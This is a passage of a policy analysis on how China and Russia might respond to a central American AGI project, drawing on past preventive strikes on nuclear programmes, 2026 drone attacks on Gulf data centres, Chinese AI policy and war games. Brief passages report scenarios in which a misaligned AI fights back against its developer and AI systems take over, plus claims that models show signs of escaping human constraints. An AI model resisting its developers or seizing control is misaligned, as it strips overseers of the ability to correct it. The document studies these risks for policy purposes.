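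On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's top advisers decided that it would be better to let China test a nuclear bomb than for the United States to attack alone and unprovoked. Johnson agreed. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a war with China. On 25 September the Soviet ambassador turned down one more American approach, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

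American intelligence had also misunderstood how China was making its bomb. Analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from a suspected reactor at Baotou, and in August they concluded that China would not have enough before 1965. The bomb in fact used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact. Attackers could make the same mistake with AI if they destroyed the largest data centre while the important progress was happening elsewhere.

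China did not become the aggressive nuclear power that Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Robert Johnson's first study may have mattered as much as his second, because a government has less reason to risk war over a rival's programme if it decides it can live with the programme succeeding. Chinese leaders might likewise decide they can live with American AGI, unless they expected it to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

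### Soviet threats against China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear programme. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, and about 50 Soviet soldiers died. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Moscow then alternated between offering talks and hinting at nuclear attack. On 18 August a Soviet intelligence officer asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The American record of the conversation is in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001).

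China had nuclear weapons by then, but the CIA thought it had fewer than ten missiles and a handful of bombers, which a first strike could have destroyed. Chinese leaders relied instead on a threat to answer any attack with a long conventional war, using an enormous army and a population of 700 million. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official who later defected, said the prospect of millions of Chinese crossing the border terrified the Politburo.

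Shevchenko also described a disagreement among Soviet commanders. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good by using huge nuclear weapons without restriction. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that this would mean world war, while a smaller attack would leave China able to fight on. American analysts also thought Moscow could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon or of preventing China from rebuilding.

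It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking. Gerson finds no evidence that it ever seriously considered a nuclear strike, though it may have considered a conventional one more seriously. The US State Department put the chance of an attack at well below 50 per cent, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the Soviet questions more seriously. An official American history, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), includes intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a pre-emptive strike. The history suggests that Nixon may have put American nuclear forces on alert that October to deter such a strike, although he may instead have wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War.

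The 1969 case is the closest of these to MAIM, since one nuclear power threatened another's most important military programme. The threat partly worked. China ignored it at first but took it seriously after the head of the CIA told reporters in August that Moscow had been asking other governments about an attack. China then agreed to negotiate over the border.

China did not slow down its nuclear programme, however, and tested two devices within a week in September. Chinese leaders also became much more frightened than Moscow probably intended. They suspected that the negotiations were cover for a surprise attack, and by mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. A government using threats to win talks about AI could run into the same problem, because threats that frighten a rival into negotiating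 may also lead it to prepare for war.

### What the great powers' restraint is worth

Three cases without an attack are only somewhat reassuring. If each crisis had carried a 50% chance of attack, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that none of them led to one.

The reasons for restraint were similar, though. Officials expected an attack to bring only a temporary gain and feared that it would start a much larger war. The same reasons would apply to an attack on an AI project, except that a delay of a few years might look more valuable if the attacker expected to reach superintelligence in the meantime.

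Countries considering an attack also wanted another power's approval. The United States sought it from the Soviet Union in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union sounded out the United States in 1969. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African nuclear plant but did not get it. China would struggle to get such approval for an attack on an American project, except perhaps from Russia.

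In all three cases, the country considering an attack was much stronger than its target. An excluded power attacking an American AGI project would be the weaker side. It would have a stronger motive, since it would be falling behind, but also more to fear from retaliation.

### Osirak and the Iraqi bomb

Israel's June 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known successful preventive strike. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

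Scholars still disagree about whether the raid on the Osirak reactor slowed Iraq's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann, citing his work with Kreps, thinks there is evidence that past strikes delayed the programmes they hit. But Richard Betts, in his 2006 article "The Osirak Fallacy", found no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's programme and thought it might have sped it up. France had supplied Osirak for civilian use, and international inspectors monitored it, so making plutonium there in secret would have been difficult. After the raid, Iraq began a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved false, so these figures may be exaggerated, but the shift to uranium enrichment is well established.

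Each side may be partly right, because the raid closed off one route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. But American bombers missed some of its nuclear facilities in 1991, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. A strike on an AI project could similarly turn an open commercial industry into a secret crash programme, which would be harder to monitor and more likely to neglect safety.

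Syria, by contrast, bulldozed the ruins of its reactor after Israel bombed it in 2007, and never rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help and was soon fighting a civil war. China and the United States have far more money and expertise of their own, so either would probably respond to an attack more as Iraq did.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it did not trust Saddam, even though the reactor was officially civilian and under inspection. Opening an AGI project to inspectors or giving it a civilian purpose might not reassure a rival that already assumed it was a threat.

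### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. American officials later estimated that it delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

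Stuxnet is somewhat encouraging for supporters of MAIM, because the attack did not start a war and Iran seems to have spent months blaming faulty equipment. But the need for secrecy limited the damage, because the worm could go unnoticed only while the failures looked ordinary. Its discovery in 2010 also allowed Iran to improve its defences.

Fifteen years later, Israel and the United States used bombs. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and on Natanz. Official estimates of the damage varied widely:

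- A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.
- The CIA's director said that key facilities would take years to rebuild.
- In July the Pentagon settled on one to two years.
- The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

The agency also lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attackers could photograph ruined buildings from space but could not easily tell how much of the programme had survived. An attack on an AI project would leave even more doubt about what survived, because someone might have copied the model's weights to another site beforehand.

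By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, less than nine months after the first strikes. This war went well beyond nuclear sites, so its effect on the nuclear programme is hard to separate from the general destruction. The return to war suggests that holding back a determined country by force takes repeated attacks. Iran's weak air defences made repeated attacks possible, but against a nuclear-armed rival they would be far more likely to escalate.

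### Data centres in the Gulf

The 2026 war also brought the first deliberate physical attacks on commercial data centres. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a third in Bahrain suffered damage. More incidents followed over the next month, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026):

| Date | Data centre | What happened |
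|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Direct hits by Iranian drones |
| 1 March | Amazon site, Bahrain | Damage, perhaps accidental |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile strike, apparently American or Israeli |
| 1 April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Drone strike, reported by the Financial Times |
| 2 April | Oracle site, Dubai | Attack claimed by Iranian state media |

The first attacks took the Amazon facilities offline. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the war zone.

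Iran very probably hit the two data centres in the UAE on purpose. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iranian strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and that a data centre is a large target. RUSI attributes the damage in the first Bahrain incident to debris from a nearby strike, while Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the site deliberately. The agency's statement does not settle the matter, because Iran had reason to claim a hit even if it had not aimed at the building.

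Iran said it hit the data centres to find out how they supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. The American armed forces do use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis. But American rules generally require military data to stay in the United States or on American bases, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites did any military work. RUSI suggests that Iran may also have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life there. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may simply have hit the data centres because they were easy to hit. Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also struck airports and hotels.

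The attacks show that a country without a modern air force can disable a data centre with drones. Most data centres have fences and guards but no air defences, and destroying some of the cooling equipment can be enough to shut down the computers. Hendrycks and his co-authors were therefore right that these buildings are vulnerable. Recovery may be harder for AI developers than for Amazon's customers, who could move to other sites, because a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips and few places have enough to spare.

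Iran's attacks are much weaker evidence that China or Russia would bomb an American AGI project. Iran was already at war and under heavy bombardment, so it had less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would. It attacked ordinary cloud services in two small countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a Chinese missile attack on a data centre in Virginia would start a war between nuclear powers. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

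A central project could still make attacks of the Iranian kind more likely in a future war. According to RUSI, a military data centre is a lawful target, but the law protects one that does only civilian work. A project under military control would lose that protection, and commercial sites that took on some of its work might lose it too.

The Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. If an allied consortium put some of its computers there to use the Gulf's cheap energy, an excluded power could damage the project without striking American soil. The United States would then have to decide how much to risk over a facility in another country.

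## How China and Russia have behaved so far

China has not yet had to respond to a central AGI project, but it has faced a milder form of exclusion since October 2022, when the United States barred companies from selling it the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States has revised the rules many times since, more often tightening than loosening them. Russia lost access to the same chips through the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine.

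The chip controls are only a partial test of how an excluded power behaves, because they deny China hardware, while a central project would also deny it knowledge and control. Chinese engineers can still read American research and study American products, and the American companies ahead of them compete with one another, so no single project stands to gain a monopoly. China would probably react more strongly to a real attempt to build superintelligence than it has to the chip controls.

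Americans have also talked a great deal about winning. Alexandr Wang, who would soon co-write the MAIM proposal, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). People in Beijing could have read such statements as signs of an American bid for dominance.

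### Chips and minerals

China wanted its own chips long before the export controls, and it set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014. But the fund's third round, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. Exclusion probably enlarged this effort but did not start it, judging by the same test of dates used for BeiDou and Tiangong.

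Steve Hsu, an American physicist who follows Chinese technology, argues in a podcast quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* that the threat of losing foreign suppliers made Chinese chip companies coordinate in a way they had not before. He also thinks the Biden administration adopted the export controls because it wrongly expected AGI within a few years. Controls that slow a rival for five years make sense if AGI arrives in three, but not if it takes fifteen and the rival has its own chips by then.

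Chinese chips are still much worse than Nvidia's. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Huawei as far behind Nvidia despite state help. Ifeng's *Tang Jie: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips. Its engineers were short of memory and bandwidth, and the documentation was so poor that they sometimes had to guess how the chips worked. The controls have clearly hurt Chinese companies, but the companies are finding ways to cope.

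China has also turned down American chips. In 2025, after Washington let Nvidia resume selling China a weakened chip called the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They cited concerns about hidden security flaws, but they also had an obvious interest in protecting domestic chipmakers. This is a bad sign for any plan to placate China with a share of a central project's benefits. If the United States can withdraw those benefits later, Beijing may prefer inferior technology that it controls.

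China has retaliated against American export controls by restricting its own exports of raw materials. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have both electronic and military uses. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths. It suspended them for a year in a deal in which the United States suspended a rule extending its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. VandeHei reports that China dominates the refining of 19 out of 20 important minerals and has put export controls on half of the 20.

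This has been China's most clearly successful response, since it made Washington give something up without violence. A central project would be exposed to the same pressure because it would need years of construction and a steady supply of hardware. China would have good reason to try this well before sabotage.

Beijing also restricts what leaves the country in other ways. In 2026, Chinese regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with a popular AI agent. Manus had tried to play down its Chinese origins through a Singapore company (*Mandate of AI* describes the case). Private companies do most of China's AI work, but the government can evidently intervene when it thinks the country is losing an important one.

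### Catching up in the open

China's leading developers release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes three such models from this year, each of which uses only a small part of its weights at any one time.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | In use at one time | Result that Zhou Li picks out |
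|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Fourth of 189 models in an independent ranking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Close to the best closed models at coding |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 743 billion | 40 billion | Ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws |

These results are from mid-2026 and were chosen by someone who wanted to show China in a good light. VandeHei says most experts put China about half a year behind the American frontier, with a fraction of the investment, though nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. Chinese models are already very widely used. Five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, come from Chinese companies.

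Chinese companies may be catching up partly by copying American models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using large numbers of fake accounts to distill Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and it is hard to tell from outside how much distillation contributed to those companies' progress. Distillation requires only access to a product, so a central project that kept its best systems off the market would close this route and give China more reason to steal the weights.

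The Chinese government seems more interested in using AI than in having the most advanced AI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and gives computing power its own chapter. The government wants AI in use across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. VandeHei connects this to problems that have little to do with the United States, such as an ageing population and a weak domestic economy. Some of this push would surely have happened without chip controls.

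### Is there a crash programme?

None of this amounts to an AGI counterproject. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress partly from necessity, because they lack the resources to race the Americans directly, and partly from choice, because the government's priorities lie elsewhere. In the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, similarly describes the focus on AGI and superintelligence as particularly American.

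Chinese companies' release of open-weight models is good evidence for this view. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the future would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to the Americans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. If Moonshot and DeepSeek suddenly stopped releasing their model weights, that would be a reason to worry, although they might stop just to make more money.

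China could have a secret programme that outsiders have missed, especially a small one. A programme large enough to overtake the American companies would be much harder to hide, at least while Zhipu is still struggling to make domestic chips work for its ordinary customers. It would need a great many advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and would have to take researchers from companies whose staff are fairly well known abroad.

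The more serious reservation is that this could change quickly. China already has the researchers and the companies, and VandeHei cites an estimate that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Zhou Li reports that the industry generally believes electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on expanding AI. If that is right, a Chinese crash programme would begin with the hardest part of the construction already under way, whereas Stalin's atomic bomb programme first had to find uranium.

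### Signs of change

Some Chinese academics now describe the competition in the terms Americans use. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, Laura Zhou (2026) reports on a July article by Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus. Huang argued that if China lost the race, it would lose its technological independence, and that its decline might even weaken its position on Taiwan.

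However, he thinks state universities and their bureaucratic targets stifle the creativity that AI research needs, so he wants leading companies to take over basic research and the training of talent. He also wants the government to strongly support open-source AI. This would be a national effort of a sort, but close to the opposite of a secret state-run project. The proposal is one academic's opinion, published on an institute's social media account.

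Chinese developers have become much more open about trying to build AI that improves itself, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which had said that its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for building self-improving AI, "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

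Zhipu has made the strongest public claims about self-improvement. Its co-founder Tang Jie announced in September that one of the company's models had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it, roughly tripling how much work the system could do. In one case the model found that a data transfer was taking more than 30 per cent of the running time and cut this to under 1 per cent. Tang said that Zhipu was still far from full self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" now existed. People still set the goals and check every risky change.

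Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before, and it has earmarked 60 per cent of this, about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion), for self-improvement. It plans for each model to produce training data and practice tasks for the next one, as well as better software. The sum is large for one company, but only about 3 per cent of what a year at the Manhattan Project's rate would cost today.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone is sceptical of the excitement. Its article *Three million sandboxes a day* concludes that no Chinese company yet dares to let AI alter a model's weights directly, and that they are all improving "the machine that makes AI" instead. Such improvements are still valuable. American companies also began by using AI to speed up their engineers, and as the earlier discussion of red lines showed, it is hard to say when this turns into something more dangerous.

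Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI and also expects it to make human oversight harder. But most of this work looks like companies following other companies, and would probably continue whatever the two governments did. jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, it has a reason to compete with an American project but much less reason to attack one.

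### What visitors have heard

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China around the end of 2024 and described his conversations there in *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" could backfire*. He got the impression that China had the skill to compete for AGI but lacked the money and the will. When he asked what might make the government race, most people did not know. One suggestion was that a prominent AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if the project openly aimed at American dominance.

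Todd concluded that an American Manhattan Project could easily be self-defeating. On this view, if the United States wants to keep its lead, it should say as little as possible and hope that China does not change course. If it does launch a project, it should first make its export controls much stricter.

This is thin evidence for an important claim. Most of the people Todd asked had no answer, so the finding may rest on what very few of them suggested. People who meet a visiting Western writer to talk about AGI are an unusual group, and they were guessing about decisions a handful of senior officials would make. Anyone who wanted to discourage an American project also had reason to tell him it would backfire. The conversations took place before DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI, so some of what he heard about money and will may be out of date.

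The suggestion matches what Mueller, Hadshar and Davidson expect on theoretical grounds. That is mildly encouraging, but people interested in AGI tend to read the same essays in both countries, so the two views may not have arisen independently.

*america against china against america*, another traveller's account, describes a different mood. An engineer in Shenzhen said that he worked from midnight to midnight, seven days a week, and that he and his colleagues "don't think about risks at all". He said China felt bullied and the Americans could no longer slow it down. The account concludes that export controls were only feeding the engineers' patriotism. This is also an anecdote, and it is consistent with Todd's account if the engineers were already racing while the government was not.

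The Super Intelligence Force may now be a modest test of Todd's idea. In the Force's first two months, China announced no crash programme in response, and its president discussed AI safety with Trump. But the Force does not build AI, and two months is too short for a large bureaucracy to change course.

### What Beijing says it fears

Chinese officials have usually described the dangers of AI in terms of social order. In September, after a week of American warnings that AI could destroy humanity, China dismissed them as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column argues that Beijing is more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. That month, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned of "cognitive warfare against China" and of threats to its political system.

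This fear could make a government hostile to an American project even if it does not believe in superintelligence. A government that worries about foreign AI turning its citizens against it may see the project as a tool for propaganda and subversion, and would then want to hack or obstruct it even if the project never got near AGI. Assurances about military use would not address this worry.

An essay of 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further than Chen had. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. China had already named loss of control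 as a danger in a safety framework published in September, as Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, noted in Zhang's interview *If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?* (2026).

The *Qiushi* passage is easy to overinterpret. It is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. jacquesthibs points out that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing suggests that countries build trust by starting with uncontroversial projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and does not call for slower development.

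Qing is much harsher about exclusion. The essay blames unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and for bypassing the United Nations to form small clubs. It says this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. An allied AGI consortium would be such a club, so it would confirm a complaint the party already makes. Beijing would be unlikely to see it as a safety measure, even if its members called it one.

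### The 2026 talks

The US and China have also been talking. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and on 26 September both sides announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The announcement followed up on the leaders' discussion in Beijing in May. There were no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could stop some disputes from getting worse.

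Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The United States had just tightened its restrictions on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to the new goodwill. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

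The American and Chinese accounts agree about the channel and not much else:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology, September | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | *Qiushi* still used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in November |
| Limits on AI, November | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | A short official record with little further detail |

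The American account of the Shenzhen meeting may be accurate, since Chinese records of such meetings are often brief. Part of it would also build on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account would extend this principle to military decisions in general. But neither government can hold the other to this until both publish the same text.

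It is also unclear what Trump meant by guardrails. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. They may have had in mind promises between governments, such as limits on military use, that would not restrict companies. Such promises would do little about a race to superintelligence.

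China kept talking to the United States despite the new chip rules, so exclusion and bargaining can evidently coexist, at least while the exclusion is partial. The channel could also be useful in a crisis. If an American training run failed mysteriously, American officials could ask Beijing about it before deciding that it was sabotage. Miailhe wants China and the United States to first agree on red lines for loss of control and malicious use. They could start with basic work on detecting and responding to incidents, and gradually bring in other countries. He thinks the two countries depend on each other enough to make this possible, because American chips matter in China and Chinese models are popular worldwide.

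### Russia

Russia is in a much weaker position than China. No Russian model is among the world's leaders. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex do most of the country's AI development with few advanced chips, and many Russian programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. But Vladimir Putin has long held the belief that makes an excluded power dangerous. He told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world." At the end of 2024 he ordered the government and Sber to work with China on AI.

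China's open weights give Russia a fairly cheap way to follow the leading AI developers quickly. Russian developers can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, even if they struggle to find enough chips to run them for many users. Russia would therefore suffer badly if China stopped releasing its models, whether China made that choice alone or accepted it as a condition of joining a consortium that gave it a share in an American project.

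Because of this weakness, Delaney, writing for IAPS, thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project. China can hope to catch up, and it would risk American retaliation against its large AI industry, while Russia has no such industry to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes much the same prediction about Putin, but the prediction comes from the same argument for deterrence and adds no separate evidence.

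Russia has recent experience with sabotage. In March 2024, men recruited by the Wagner group burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite internet equipment. That July, firebombs hidden in parcels went off at depots in Germany and Britain, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence. Poland has blamed Russia for an explosion on a railway line in November 2025 and for a cyberattack on wind farms, solar farms and a heating plant the following month. Russia denies responsibility for such attacks.

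The methods would suit an attack on an AI project. Delaney's list of possible actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. Russian agencies have hired amateurs in Europe in much the same way, often over the internet and for small sums. The recruits are easy to disown, though many get caught.

But these attacks were mostly meant to disrupt aid to Ukraine and frighten the countries that send it. None is known to have been an attempt to slow down AI. The damage was also modest. A burned warehouse or a few hours without power would not stop a well-funded project with several sites, and an attack big enough to do so would be much harder to deny. Russia has so far avoided anything in NATO countries likely to start a war.

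Russia's position is still awkward for anyone planning a central project. It has no part in the AI channel or the guardrails, which are between Washington and Beijing. Russia has little AI development to give up in a deal, so it can only offer not to interfere, and that offer is worth something only if it looks capable of interfering.

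## War games, scenarios and expert estimates

Researchers have also used role-playing games to study how a rival might respond to a leading AGI project. Players act as governments or companies in an imagined race to AGI, and a facilitator decides the outcome of each move. Three series of these games total about 120 sessions. A few analysts have given numerical estimates of what they expect. Oscar Delaney does this most explicitly, using three separate estimates to give MAIM's prediction a one in four chance of being correct.

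### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between 2020 and 2024. There are usually four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either choice secret. The goal is to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI, which is close to AGI.

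Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching AGI first, though they do not give a count. A typical attack was a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt or steal Alphabet's project. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

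The facilitators often saw a country that was behind start a conflict because it feared that the winner's power and values would become permanent, and the conflict undid the leader's strong safety work. A rival may therefore attack a central project even if the project uses its lead responsibly. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that lets both systems of government survive.

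Other results from the games favored centralization. Nationalizing the companies, especially alongside an international agreement, gave players their best chance of coordinating. Chinese attacks were also more common when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were both neglecting safety, so merging them might remove one motive for attack. But players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, and when they did, someone usually broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment over safety, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

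Some of this behaviour comes from the rules. Military and cyber power count towards winning, so players accumulate them. After a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each side whether it will comply or cheat, which reminds everyone that cheating is possible. The game also has a last turn, and players have less reason to wait or keep their word when they won't face the consequences afterwards.

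The players were also an unusual group. Many worked on AI or were training to. At least 21 of the games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, with none recorded in China. Players tended to portray China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This is mostly a Western idea of China, though it may be accurate. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, and they filled in standard notes for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to unsettle confident players, and later found to their chagrin that the faster pace was more accurate.

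### An American response to a Chinese project

In RAND's exercises, Americans advise the president during an AGI crisis. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. In one scenario, Two Moonshots, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

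*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a game. Players often wanted to help American companies go faster by giving them more capital, looser energy rules and access to secret government data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a real advantage favoured more aggressive action and were more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

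This supports Mueller's view that reactions depend on what leaders believe about AGI. If Chinese officials are similarly divided, China could respond to the same American project with a crash programme or an offer of talks, depending on which officials had the most influence. But the players were advising the country ahead in AI, and officials in a country that is behind may see fewer choices.

### AI 2027 and its exercises

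In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario informed by roughly 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research into a single state-backed effort and steals the weights of a leading American model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centre. In one of the two endings, the US government gives the leading American company its competitors' computing power, and the company uses its longer lead to make its AI safe.

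That ending is close to the case for a central project, but it is the AI Futures Project's judgement of what could happen, not evidence that the plan would work. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* shows how much depends on such judgements. It kept the timeline the same but changed two main assumptions, including whether a misaligned AI fights back when its developer acts against it, and most of the later events came out very differently.

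The AI Futures Project also runs its exercise for outside groups. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Steven Adler recalls playing the AI system, a role that involved rolling dice. Each 30-minute round represented a few months.

Two other sessions differed in which government wanted to pause AI. In the first, a worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause, and humans easily stayed in control. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which also refused to accept American dominance. China had nothing to offer the United States, which led in AI and did not want to pause. Even Brazil would not support China's proposal because it feared opposing Washington, and the AI systems won easily.

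The second session began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China could have bargained harder and earlier. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that an excluded power that sincerely wants a deal may still fail to get one because it has too little leverage. It would then be left with the more violent options.

### Misreadings and probabilities

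Games are good at revealing consequences that people would miss in desk analysis. In the second of those sessions, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more valuable, because each month of its chip production now added proportionally more to the computing power that remained. A government planning to strike data centres might not have considered that doing so would also raise the stakes in the Taiwan Strait.

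Games also reveal misunderstandings. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A central project could easily cause the same confusion by putting air defences around its data centres.

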